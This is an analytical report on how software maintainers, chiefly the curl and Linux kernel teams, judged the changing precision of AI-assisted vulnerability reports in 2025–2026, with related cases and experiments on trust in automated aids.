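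The share of reports that the curl team confirmed fell by more than half in 2025 and recovered in spring 2026. Nobody announced either change, but the team kept reading every report, so the same reviewers saw reports get worse and then better. The code-checker companies could not provide such a case. The team noticed each change about as soon as careful counting would have revealed it. However, nearly all the evidence comes from Stenberg's own posts and emails. It consists of confirmation rates, and nobody measured the team's trust or acceptance thresholds directly.

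### The team and its bug bounty

In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting genuine flaws (Stenberg, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, 2026). Researchers sent reports through HackerOne, a website that runs such schemes. Rewards ranged from $500 for minor flaws to $10,000 for critical ones (Brockmeier, *Open source security in spite of AI*, 2026). By July 2025, curl had paid more than $90,000 for 81 flaws (Stenberg, *Death by a thousand slops*, 2025).

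The curl team answers a new report within an hour on average, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). The team quickly dismisses most reports. Some describe ordinary bugs that don't threaten users' security, and the team moves these to its public bug list. It grades each genuine vulnerability LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or CRITICAL, writes a fix and publishes a warning with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. In 2025, a report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each.

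### The confirmed rate and the team's responses

| Period | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | What the team changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to spring 2025 | 520 | 15% | Paid for confirmed flaws |
| 2024 | 86 | Almost 13% | |
| January to November 2025 | 140 | Below 6% | From May, asked senders about AI use and banned those who sent AI "slop" |
| February 2026 | 8 | 1 report | Stopped paying and moved from HackerOne to GitHub |
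| March and April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% | Returned to HackerOne, still without payment |
| July 2026 | None accepted | | Closed for a month |
| First week of August 2026 | 7 | 1 report | Reopened |
| 5 November 2026 | 45 in one batch | 11% | From 26 October, handled lesser flaws in public |

The six-year totals come from a post Stenberg published under the name bagder. The counts for 2024 and 2025 come from his weekly email of 28 November 2025.

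Stenberg uses "AI slop" to mean worthless reports that people generate with AI. The team labelled six reports as slop in 2024 and 28 in the first 11 months of 2025. The increase explains only part of the fall in the confirmed rate, which would still have dropped from about 14% to 7% without the labelled reports. Stenberg suspected that many of the other senders had also relied on AI to reach their wrong conclusions, but the team couldn't tell which ones.

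On 6 May 2025, Stenberg announced that everyone who sent a report would have to say whether they had used AI, and that those who had could expect extra questions to check that they understood the problem. The team would also instantly ban anyone who sent slop. He added that the team had not yet seen one valid report made with AI's help (quoted in Willison, 2025).

In effect, the team set a higher acceptance threshold for reports whose senders admitted using AI, which gave senders a reason to lie. Brockmeier reports that asking about AI use worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting to it. Bans did little because senders could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat.

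The curl project ended its bounty on 31 January 2026. Stenberg explained in an email on 16 January that the aim was to remove the incentive to send poorly researched reports. The team had received seven reports in 16 hours that week, and none described a vulnerability, although some described real bugs.

The team moved to GitHub at the same time but returned to HackerOne within a month. One problem Stenberg lists in *curl security moves again* (2026) is that GitHub offered no way to label reports as slop or publish the invalid ones. That would have made it harder for the team to track its confirmed rate and for outsiders to check it.

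### How quickly the team noticed

The curl team recognised the 2025 fall in its confirmed rate about as early as was statistically possible. By the approximation in the statistics section, it takes about 59 checked reports to notice a fall from 15% to 5%. Curl was receiving two reports a week, so it had received about 50 in 2025 when Stenberg published a confirmed rate of about 5% in July.

The May announcement came earlier, after about 35 reports. Stenberg was reacting to what the reports contained as well as to how many were false. One report that month described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. It included fake output from a debugging tool and blamed a function that did not exist. Stenberg later said he had wasted far too much time on it because he was still inexperienced with such reports. The team may therefore have become better at spotting invented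 reports as well as more suspicious of them.

Stenberg's claim that no valid report had involved AI was harder to justify. The team recognised AI mainly by its mistakes and style, so it could have credited a good report to a human if the sender had used AI carefully and rewritten the result. In an email on 13 December 2025, Stenberg wrote that all three confirmed flaws awaiting publication had come from AI tools. curl also received two reports that week that were clearly slop.

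Stenberg's statements in 2026 show how the team's view changed as reports improved:

- On 4 February, early figures suggested to Stenberg that ending the bounty might not make much difference.
- On 12 February, fewer reports were arriving, but Stenberg couldn't tell why, and slop had already reached the new inbox on GitHub.
- On 13 March, Stenberg thought it was much too early to draw conclusions, though slop might have become less common.
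- On 20 March, Stenberg wrote that obvious slop remained less common than before the bounty ended.
- On 3 April, Stenberg said that a flood of slop had become a flood of ordinary reports, many of them very good, as Willison (2026) records.
- On 18 April, Stenberg declared that the time of large amounts of slop was over.

curl thus took about five weeks after returning to HackerOne to recognise the improvement. Noticing a rise in precision from 5% to 15% takes about 43 checked reports. curl received six reports in one week of March and ten in the week before 4 April, so it probably received between 30 and 50 over those five weeks.

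Later that April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the reports had changed from the day curl returned to HackerOne. The emails from March are much more tentative, and they are better evidence of what the team knew at the time. The 15–16% figure in Stenberg's post may also rest on few cases, since only six confirmed flaws were awaiting publication on 18 April.

The curl team avoided the hot stove effect. Distrust led it to question and ban senders, but it still investigated every report it received, so it learned the outcome of each one when good reports became more common.

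People outside the team had much less evidence. In *ignore the slop* (22 October 2026), Stenberg wrote that many users still seemed to believe AI was flooding curl with invented reports, more than six months after the team had concluded otherwise. The end of the bounty had received a lot of media coverage, and people who read about it then would have had little reason to check again. Stenberg gives no figures on how common this belief is.

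Nobody has shown how many real flaws the team rejected while most reports were bad. One sender appealed against a rejection from December 2025. The report described a mistake in how curl checks a website's identity, which mattered only under several very unlikely conditions. The team fixed the mistake but refused to call it a vulnerability. MITRE, which rules on such disputes, sided with the team in June 2026, according to Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* (2026). A single appeal can't establish how often the team was wrong, but curl publishes closed reports, so somebody could re-examine a random sample of the rejected ones.

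### Two AI scans and two meanings of "true"

In April 2026, Anthropic said its AI model Mythos was so good at finding security flaws that it would initially give access only to selected organisations. Someone with access scanned curl and sent the team the results on 6 May. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, a word that amused Stenberg because only the AI had confirmed them. Stenberg writes in his post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the team accepted one, at severity LOW. The team judged another to be an ordinary bug and the other three to be false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes.

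Only one of the scan's five claimed vulnerabilities (20%) was confirmed, but five claims are too few to judge a tool. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate is about 1% to 72%. The scan also listed about 20 problems that it did not call vulnerabilities, and hardly any were false.

A larger batch arrived on 5 November from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important open-source software for flaws. curl had joined the service a few days earlier. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the email announced 45 vulnerabilities, 44 of them rated LOW and one MEDIUM. Stenberg reports the team's first verdicts:

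- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of severity LOW.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 was the reverse of the truth. It recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the very vulnerability it warned about.

The scanner's precision was therefore 11% if only vulnerabilities count as true, and 91% if any real problem does. A programmer deciding whether to look for a bug should start from odds of about 10 to 1 that there is one, while someone deciding whether to issue a security warning should start from odds of 8 to 1 against a vulnerability. By the formula for the best threshold, the second decision would require evidence about 80 times as strong as the first if the consequences of error were the same for both.

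The choice of definition also affects how much curl's reports seem to have improved:

| Source of reports | Vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty, 2019 to spring 2025 | 15% | 35% |
| Reports in 2026 before the OSS-Scanner batch | 15–16% in April | Nearly 60% |
| Mythos scan | 20% | 40% |
| OSS-Scanner batch | 11% | 91% |

The figure of nearly 60% adds the confirmed rate from April to the average share of ordinary bugs earlier in 2026, which was about 43%. The confirmed rate in 2026 had only returned to the bounty's long-run average, but the combined share of confirmed vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs was much higher than it had ever been. This explains how Stenberg could describe the quality of reports as unprecedented.

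### A higher bar for LOW

The 11% also reflects a change in the team's standard. By November, the team had decided to gradually raise the requirements for a LOW vulnerability and to treat more far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs. Stenberg had long argued that some risks are too small to deserve a CVE number, because each CVE makes security staff around the world check and update their software. AI tools also kept finding strange combinations of curl's options that could cause trouble in theory but nobody was likely to use.

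A stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability lowers the confirmed rate even if the reports stay the same. Suppose 16 of every 100 reports describe vulnerabilities by the old standard, and the new one reclassifies five of them as bugs. The confirmed rate falls from 16% to 11%, but the senders are no less accurate than before. This differs from raising the acceptance threshold, because the team may be certain that the problem exists and still decide that it isn't a vulnerability.

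The OSS-Scanner batch is poor evidence that precision had fallen since the spring. Only two more confirmed vulnerabilities would have brought it up to the rate from April, and chance could explain the gap. If each claim had a 15% chance of being a vulnerability, a batch of 45 would contain five or fewer about 31% of the time.

Stenberg concluded that the scanner's reports were of high quality but that it far too often labeled bugs as vulnerabilities. The batch contained about seven ordinary bugs for every vulnerability, compared with just under three in other reports that year. Some of this difference must come from the stricter standard, but the published counts don't show how much. To find out, the team would have to judge some of the spring's reports by the new standard, or some of November's by the old one.

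The distinction between a bug and a vulnerability was already uncertain before the change. On 17 April, the team confirmed a vulnerability that would have been its seventh awaiting publication, then reclassified it as a bug.

### Why the reports improved

At around the same time, AI tools got better, curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports, the team changed platforms twice, and different people began sending reports. The evidence is strongest for better tools.

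In the team's experience, AI scans became much more accurate. In October 2025, the team finished checking 809 possible problems found by two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% were real, according to Stenberg's email of 17 October. In March 2026, another tool produced almost 100 findings, which Stenberg estimated were 80–90% accurate. In November, 91% of OSS-Scanner's claimed vulnerabilities were real problems of some kind. The bounty and the choice of platform can hardly explain this trend, because these findings came from scans, not from strangers seeking rewards.

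The comparison isn't exact, because the tools were different and any tool can gain precision by reporting only its most certain findings. Stenberg also made the March estimate before the team had worked through the list. But more than 20 other open-source projects told him in April that they too were receiving more and better reports, which suggests the cause wasn't specific to curl.

Removing the payment may have reduced slop, but the timing makes this hard to prove. curl received 20 reports in the first 16 days of January and only eight during its month on GitHub. Stenberg wrote on 27 February that reports started arriving again as soon as HackerOne reopened. The platform therefore seems to have affected how many people sent reports, but it doesn't explain the lasting drop in slop, because slop stayed rare after curl returned to HackerOne.

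curl still offered no payment after the return, so the lack of payment could explain why slop stayed rare. Better AI tools could also explain it, if the people who used to send slop were now sending accurate reports. Slop can also increase without payment. At a conference where Stenberg spoke in February, an audience member said that poor reports to their own project had risen by 600%, although it had never had a bounty.

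The mix of senders also changed. Engineers at Aisle, the company behind one of the tools, found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities over about a year. Stenberg wrote in an email on 5 September 2026 that most of the reports waiting for the team came from them. If professional teams are more accurate than other senders, their growing share would by itself raise the confirmed rate. Comparing reports from people who wrote to curl both before and after March 2026 would help separate this effect from the others.

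### Why better reports meant more work

In 2025, curl was on course to receive about 150 reports and confirm about nine. At twice that volume and a confirmed rate of 15.5%, it would confirm about 48 a year, close to the 50 that Stenberg predicted in April 2026. Reports that did not describe a vulnerability would also rise, from about 145 to 260 a year, despite the higher precision. The team confirmed even more vulnerabilities than projected, reaching 81 for the year by November.

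A true report also takes longer to handle than an obviously false one. The team has to reproduce the problem, work out when it entered the code, write a fix and an advisory, and discuss them with the sender. Stenberg estimates that this takes hours to days per issue in his October 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. AI-written reports are often hundreds of lines long, and several people may report the same flaw after running similar tools. The slides also quote an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large program cost $315 but checking its 3,560 findings would cost $128,000.

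The load left less time for other work. Stenberg wrote on 18 May that the team had received 18 reports in one day that month, as many as it used to get in two months. In June, he apologised to other contributors for not reviewing more of their proposed changes. In terms of the distinction drawn in the alarm research, this was overload rather than distrust, because the team now considered most reports accurate.

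curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg describes the relief that the maintainers felt within days. The first report came half an hour after the project reopened on 3 August, but the backlog they had feared did not appear. Only seven reports arrived that week, and the team confirmed one, according to Stenberg's email of 8 August. A slop report on 14 August led to another ban, and Stenberg took it as confirmation that the era of slop was not entirely over.

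On 24 October, Stenberg wrote that about ten reports were arriving each day. Two days later, the team began asking people to report LOW and MEDIUM flaws publicly on GitHub. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg accepts that this won't reduce the work per report and will give attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw, but he hopes more people will help assess reports and check fixes.

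The curl team also responded to the load by raising the bar for LOW-severity vulnerabilities. Higher precision alone is a reason to accept reports on less evidence, as the formula for the best threshold shows. But the team had less time to spare, and each minor vulnerability it accepted also created work for curl's users. A reviewer can therefore reasonably become stricter about minor problems while trusting the reports more.

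In November, Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider its participation in OSS-Scanner if the findings remained so trivial. Yet on 15 September the team had received a report of a flaw that an Anthropic employee found with the same scanner. The team rated the flaw HIGH, its first such rating since October 2023. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The team confirmed it within hours and brought forward its next release by two weeks.

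## Other cases: the Linux kernel, bug bounties and child-abuse tips

curl changed its payments and its reporting platform shortly before its reports improved, so its experience could have been unusual. But the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, saw a similar swing at about the same time. Researchers report kernel flaws to a private mailing list, and nobody warned the developers who read it that reports were about to get worse, or later better. The evidence about precision consists of these developers' impressions, not counts of true and false reports.

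### From slop to real bugs

Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, described the change in reports to the kernel security list in a March 2026 comment that Willison (2026) reproduces. About two years earlier, the list received two or three reports a week. Over the past year that had grown to about ten a week, and the whole increase was AI slop. Since January 2026, the list had received five to ten a day, most of them correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to handle them.

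These numbers put rough limits on precision. If everything above the earlier level was slop, at most about 30% of reports were true in 2025. If 60% were true in early 2026, the list was getting 21 to 42 true reports a week, up from at most three, and 14 to 28 false ones, up from at most ten. Precision had at least doubled, but the maintainers had more false reports to reject.

Noticing a rise in precision from 30% to 60% takes about 16 checked reports, by the approximation in the statistics section. The kernel list received that many in two or three days. Less popular open-source projects used to get about one report a month, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). At that rate, noticing the same improvement would take more than a year.

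Accounts of the bad period differ. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a member of the kernel security team since 2005, estimated that the team was getting about one AI-hallucinated report a week (LWN, *Quote of the week*, 2025). Tarreau's figures imply at least seven worthless ones. Kroah-Hartman may have been describing an earlier part of the year, or counting only reports of flaws that didn't exist.

At least one sceptic changed their mind when the reports improved. In a March 2026 discussion, hanno (2026) admitted to probably being biased towards stories of AI failing. One or two valid reports from an AI tool had not impressed them, because a company with enough money and experts could have found those flaws in other ways, but they wrote that valid reports were now turning up everywhere. This was a sensible way to weigh the evidence, because a company can choose which successes to publicise but can't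 control what dozens of maintainers receive.

Kroah-Hartman replied that the improvement was real. A developer of systemd, which manages other software on many Linux systems, said the quality of reports to that project had risen sharply in late 2025. Nobody in the discussion established why it happened then.

### Correct reports that waste time

On 17 May 2026, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable" in a post that Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) quotes at length. He complained that different people kept finding the same bugs with the same tools. Maintainers spent their time forwarding reports or explaining that somebody had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier. Because the list was private, senders couldn't see that others had already reported the same bug.

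A second report of a flaw is normally good evidence that the flaw is real. It is weaker if both reporters used the same tool, because a tool that wrongly flags some code for one person will probably flag it for the next.

A report can also be true and new without needing the security team's attention. *Security bugs*, the Linux kernel's guide for people who report flaws, explains that most reports to the team describe ordinary bugs and many others describe bugs that developers have already fixed. According to the guide, reporters should also avoid taking up a maintainer's time with unimportant flaws in code that hardly anyone uses, such as drivers for very old hardware.

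Suppose that 100 reports arrive and the maintainers ask four questions in turn. The numbers here are invented:

| Question | Reports still in the running |
|---|---|
| Is the bug real? | 75 |
| Is it new, with no earlier report or fix? | 45 |
| Does it give an attacker a real advantage? | 15 |
| Does it affect software that people still use? | 10 |

The precision of this batch ranges from 10% to 75%, depending on what counts as a true report. A team that accepted only new bugs would reject 55 reports, 30 of which describe something real. If the team then treated its confirmed rate of 45% as a measure of accuracy, it would trust its senders too little.

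Kernel flaws with a CVE number have also increased, from about 500 per release to nearly 2,000, according to Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026). Most are low-priority, and many are in old or obscure drivers.

Precision could fall again even if the tools stay as good as they are. Replying to Tarreau in *Significant raise of reports*, rgmoore (2026) agreed that people are reporting bugs faster than developers write them, and so are clearing an old backlog. If so, the base rate of bugs is falling, and maintainers who have learned to trust these tools will get no warning that precision is falling with it.

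### The kernel's new rules

Torvalds's complaint accompanied new rules for reports produced with AI. Anyone who finds a bug with AI must now treat it as public, because the security team has found that several researchers often discover such a bug on the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* explains that reporters should send these bugs directly to the developers responsible for the code, not to the private list. They should withhold the code that triggers the bug until a maintainer asks for it.

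The rules also require short reports in plain text, with a tested way to reproduce the bug and, if possible, a tested fix. Tarreau (2026) explains in *Documentation*, the patch that introduced these requirements, that people often send AI findings without checking them, which leaves the maintainers to do it. Reports usually meet the team's standards when the sender has verified both the bug and the fix.

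A working demonstration helps because it is much easier to produce for a real bug than for an imaginary one. In signal detection terms, it raises the reviewer's d′, so the team can reject more false reports without rejecting more true ones. The guide also treats any bug that nobody can reproduce as unexploitable by definition. This rule is convenient for the team but too strong, because an attacker with more skill or time may succeed where the sender failed.

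Demonstrations don't reduce duplicates, because every sender can demonstrate the same bug. Public reporting should reduce them, as long as senders check what others have posted. It also reveals the bug to attackers before a fix is ready, but this matters less if attackers can find it with the same tools.

Although the team has become stricter in some ways, its guide tells people who are unsure whether a bug is a security problem to report it privately, because the team would rather read a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability. Kroah-Hartman says in *LLMs and the kernel security process* that the team has also started to document which threats the kernel should withstand, and that there is funding for a full-time developer to help.

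In the same slides, Kroah-Hartman warns that even the best AI models are still wrong a quarter of the time. He doesn't specify what they get wrong, and the warning comes just after a slide about fixing bugs, so it may not refer to reports. In another talk, *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, he describes both reports and fixes as real.

### How much an outside report is worth

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that maintainers no longer owe vulnerability reports special treatment. For years, he told new team members that they could ignore other kinds of feedback but not these reports. Outsiders told the team about a flaw and kept it secret until the team had released a fix. Valsorda argues that neither the information nor the secrecy is worth much now that maintainers and attackers can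 run the same AI models. The hard part is working out which findings are real, and a stranger can't help much with that.

Rejecting a true report does less harm if the maintainers would soon have found the flaw themselves. By the formula for the best threshold, if that harm falls to a quarter of what it was, a reviewer should demand four times as much evidence, even if reports are as accurate as before.

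The duplicate reports that the kernel receives every day support Valsorda's premise, but only for flaws that are easy for AI tools to find. The most valuable outside report is one that nobody else would have sent, and duplicates don't show how common such reports are. A project could find out by scanning its own code and counting how many confirmed outside reports the scan had missed. The argument also assumes that maintainers run such scans, which volunteers may not have time to do.

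Valsorda also believes that an inbox of outside reports contains about the same share of real findings as a model's raw output. At curl, the one large scan whose results the team published in November 2026 had a higher share of real findings than the inbox, at least if ordinary bugs count as real. That would strengthen the case for scanning first, though it is only one batch.

Casey Ellis, who helped build the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, defends both the value of outside reports and the people who sort them. *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) estimates that true and false reports have both increased about tenfold. Bugcrowd and others designed their queues so that reviewers would almost never reject a real vulnerability. A wrong rejection left the flaw in place and might convince a good researcher not to report the next one, whereas a plausible false report took a skilled person about an hour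 to check. Reviewers can close obvious junk quickly, so this policy worked while few reports were plausible but wrong.

If true and false reports both increase tenfold, precision stays the same. Reviewers who then investigate a smaller share of reports may be short of time, though the people sending the reports could mistake this for distrust.

Ellis says bounty programmes most often respond by restricting who can report. They limit AI-assisted submissions or researchers with weaker reputations, or allow each person only one report at a time. Ellis accepts these restrictions as a temporary measure but thinks they are wrong in the long term, because a real vulnerability is a risk whoever finds it. Ellis would prefer to educate researchers and give them better tools. A company that earns money from outside reports has an obvious interest in keeping them coming. Even so, strict reviewing will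 lower precision if it drives away the most accurate researchers first.

The restrictions also affect the evidence differently. A limit of one report at a time gives people a reason to send their best finding first. A limit based on reputation leaves newcomers few chances to show that they are accurate, which is another example of the hot stove effect.

In *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (2026), Michael Catanzaro, a developer of the GNOME desktop for Linux, makes a similar case against banning AI-generated reports. Catanzaro agrees that most were slop for most of 2025, but describes most of those arriving now as pretty good. Some GNOME maintainers still prohibit AI-generated text in reports. Catanzaro argues that this amounts to refusing nearly all vulnerability reports, because people now write the overwhelming majority of them with AI. Catanzaro wants these maintainers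 to change their policies and GNOME to stop depending on projects that don't.

Catanzaro admits that the reports are unpleasant to read. They tend to be long and exaggerate the danger, and invented crash records are not uncommon. Other GNOME developers reply that senders should at least rewrite the AI's text themselves. Catanzaro answers that someone who finds 100 flaws would need months to rewrite all the reports, and would probably give up or publish the flaws elsewhere.

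The kernel's rules only partly conflict with this advice. Both allow people to use AI, but the kernel team asks senders for more work and may lose some true reports as a result. Losing senders probably hurts a project as prominent as the kernel less than it would hurt a small GNOME application. A total ban also keeps maintainers who adopted it when reports were bad from seeing for themselves that reports have improved.

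### How widespread the improvement was

The testimony from these projects is not fully independent. Kroah-Hartman and a developer who spoke for curl backed each other up in the same discussion, and Catanzaro links to Stenberg's account of curl. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), a news report on a Linux Foundation survey, also uses curl as its example of a project where the problem eased.

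The survey can't show whether low-quality submissions have declined, because it is a single survey with no earlier figure for comparison. The 234 open-source developers and maintainers who responded estimated that about one in four proposed code changes was "low quality or AI-generated". In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to one in three. This category includes both good changes written with AI and bad changes written by hand. The figures also cover code changes, not vulnerability reports.

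Code changes may have got worse while vulnerability reports got better. A sender can test whether a security flaw is real by trying to trigger it, and AI tools can increasingly do this themselves. No equally simple test shows whether a new feature is well designed or whether a project's maintainers want it.

Other evidence suggests the improvement was uneven. In March 2026, the same month Tarreau and Kroah-Hartman described better reports, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that some projects were getting hundreds of reports at once. Many senders couldn't answer questions about the flaws they had reported. That makes the reports harder to check, though it doesn't prove they were false.

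Microsoft seems to have received many more reports, and better ones. According to figures Ellis relays from a conference talk by Joe Miller, submissions to the company's own reporting programme rose tenfold to about 10,000 a month, while the share with "nothing to fix" peaked at 42% and then fell to 24%. The odds that a report contained something to fix therefore rose from about 1.4:1 to about 3.2:1, so by the formula reviewers could have accepted reports on less than half as much evidence.

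But 24% of 10,000 is 2,400 empty reports a month. An engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that a reported problem doesn't exist, so these reports would occupy about 15 people full time. Before the surge, even the peak rate of 42% would have meant only about 420 a month. These figures are second-hand, and "nothing to fix" may include problems that are real but harmless.

Selection could make the improvement look larger or smaller than it was. Well-known projects attract skilled researchers and companies that want to demonstrate their tools, so the reports they receive may have improved earlier than those sent to small projects. Maintainers also have more reason to write about a dramatic change than about a queue that stayed the same. But projects that banned AI reports or closed their inboxes had little chance to observe any improvement. To measure the trend, researchers would need to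 sample projects at random and judge their old and new reports by the same standard.

### Tips about child abuse

US police who investigate child abuse have much less freedom than software maintainers to dismiss poor reports. Officers say they still have to review every tip by hand, even when it is unlikely to contain usable evidence, according to Digital Watch's *Meta AI flood of unusable abuse tips overwhelms US investigators*. A sizeable share of the tips are incomplete or involve conversations between adolescents.

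Much of the testimony comes from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators* (2026) reports that in February 2026, investigators from a national task force on internet crimes against children complained that Meta's automated tools were flooding them with "junk" tips, many of which they couldn't use to build a case. One of the investigators testified at the trial.

Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, told the court in March that federal reporting law was to blame for the flood of tips, some of them potentially useless. *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) presents this as a reply to state officials who had called many of the tips "trash". Both sides could be right. If a company risks a penalty for withholding a tip but not for sending a useless one, it has good reason to set a very low reporting threshold,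 which will lower precision.

New Mexico's officials testified for a state that was suing Meta, so they had an interest in describing the company's tips as bad. But *Meta's Exploitation Reporting Needs Work, NM Judge Told* (Salvatore, 2026) reports that in May an executive of a child protection organisation also told the judge about "ongoing quality issues" with Meta's reports. The executive added that message encryption had made it harder to pass on useful reports. New Mexico won $942 million, but the state's own summary of the case, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), concerns the design of Meta's products and its claims about safety, not the quality of its tips, so the outcome doesn't settle how many tips were unusable.

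A tip can describe a real crime and still be unusable because it lacks the image or account details that police need. The testimony is therefore better evidence of a heavy workload than of low precision in the strict sense, and it doesn't show how investigators' trust changed over time.

When reviewers must read everything, a surge in useless reports can do harm even if the reviewers' trust and acceptance threshold stay the same. Suppose a unit can review 100 tips a week and receives 100, of which 20 lead to real cases. If the number of tips doubles but still only 20 lead to real cases, the unit will leave about ten of those 20 unread in the first week, and the backlog will grow every week after that. Investigators who distrust a company's tips can't reject them unread, but they may open them last, and a child in one of the real cases would wait longer for help.

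## Trials of remedies: announcements, feedback, displayed confidence and filtering

Reviewers adjust better to a change in precision when they get a current precision figure or regular evidence of how reports turned out. But these remedies often depend on information that goes out of date when precision changes, and can then move reviewers' trust in the wrong direction. Few trials have included an unannounced change. Most compared people with and without a remedy while the automated aid's average accuracy stayed the same.

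### Telling reviewers the precision

An announcement lets reviewers move their acceptance threshold at once instead of waiting for evidence, but a wrong announcement leads to more errors. In the signal-detection example, a reviewer made 16 errors per 100 reports with the threshold at the midpoint, 11 with the right threshold and 31 with the wrong one. Acting on announcements therefore leads to fewer errors than staying at the midpoint only if the announcements are right more than about 77% of the time.

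Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how much a model's stated accuracy matters once people have seen the model perform. In the first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, they saw a model's answer and could change their own. Some had read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others had read no figure. Halfway through the 40 predictions, everyone learned that the model had got 80% of the first 20 right.

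Before the halfway feedback, people who had read a figure of 90% or 95% followed the model more often than the rest, although its answers were the same for everyone. Differences in the stated figure explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before the feedback, and only 1.4% after it. Paying people 10 cents for each correct prediction made no clear difference.

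The stated 90% came from a test on 500 people, and adding 16 correct answers out of 20 would lower it only to 89.6%, so those 20 results should hardly have mattered to someone who thought the figure still applied. Participants seem to have given their own experience much more weight than that. This would be sensible for a reviewer whose base rate differs from the vendor's, but it also means that a correct announcement may lose its influence after a short run of bad luck.

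A very poor record can nearly eliminate the effect of a high stated accuracy. In the second experiment, after people learned that the model had got only 55% right, those who had read that its accuracy was 90% no longer followed it significantly more often than those who had read 60%. In a third experiment, which used a wider gap of 50% versus 90%, the stated accuracy still had an effect.

Announcements that understate a tool's reliability may mislead people for longer than ones that overstate it. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use of Automation*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) told people that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable when it was always 75% reliable. People told 90% corrected their estimates after the first day, but people told 60% still underestimated the aid at the end, four days later in one of the two experiments. The groups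 used the aid in much the same way, so the announcements mainly affected their beliefs. If reviewers react similarly, a warning that a checker has got worse could lower their opinion of it long after its developers have fixed the problem.

Not telling people how reliable an aid is also affects their trust. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment with an aid for identifying friendly and enemy forces, in which people who didn't know the aid's reliability trusted and relied on it less than people who did.

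Some developers are required or advised to tell users about changes. A US Food and Drug Administration guidance document, finalised in December 2024, covers "predetermined change control plans", which let the maker of a medical device get approval in advance for specified updates to its AI. The guidance recommends that makers tell users what an update changed and how the device now performs, but it isn't binding. Under the EU AI Act, providers of systems classed as high-risk, such as software for selecting job candidates, must state the expected accuracy in the instructions, describe changes they have planned in advance, and design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and avoid relying on it too much. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to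 December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. An ordinary code checker is not a medical device and usually not a high-risk system. Even where the Act applies, the stated accuracy might reveal little about precision at the user's own base rate.

### Showing reviewers recent results

Reviewers can see from a summary of recent results how well the reporter has done on their own cases, which a vendor's figure can't show. Yin and colleagues' third experiment shows that such summaries work and how they can fail. Halfway through, each of the 1,042 participants learned that the model had got 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 predictions right. All participants then saw the same 20 remaining predictions, 80% of which were correct.

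People who had seen a better result followed the model more often in the second half, whatever accuracy the researchers had originally stated. In two thirds of the groups, the model's accuracy had changed from 55% or 100% to 80% without any announcement, so participants were relying on a result that no longer applied. They got no further feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how long they would have taken to correct themselves.

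One screen of feedback changed behaviour in the study by Yin and colleagues, but in the 2025 colour experiment people's trust stayed flat despite feedback on every image. One difference is that the screen gave people the model's accuracy as a percentage, whereas people in the colour experiment had to keep count themselves. The screen also showed each person's own accuracy. In a further analysis of Yin and colleagues' first two experiments, people tended to trust the model more after learning that it had outperformed them, except when it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy.

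A team could therefore show each programmer the checker's record for the past month, next to the programmer's own record on a sample of the same warnings. The period matters because a figure averaged over the past year will barely move in the month after a change, and one based on ten warnings will fluctuate even if precision is steady.

### Showing confidence for each report

A reporter can also attach a confidence figure to each report. The reviewer can then quickly accept reports with high confidence and investigate those with low confidence, instead of judging them all by the reporter's average precision.

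*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports a test of displayed confidence with 30 flight instructors in a moving simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with an aid that helped detect ice on the aircraft and recommended a response. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others also saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence. Pilots with the display stalled less often because of ice and were more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better.

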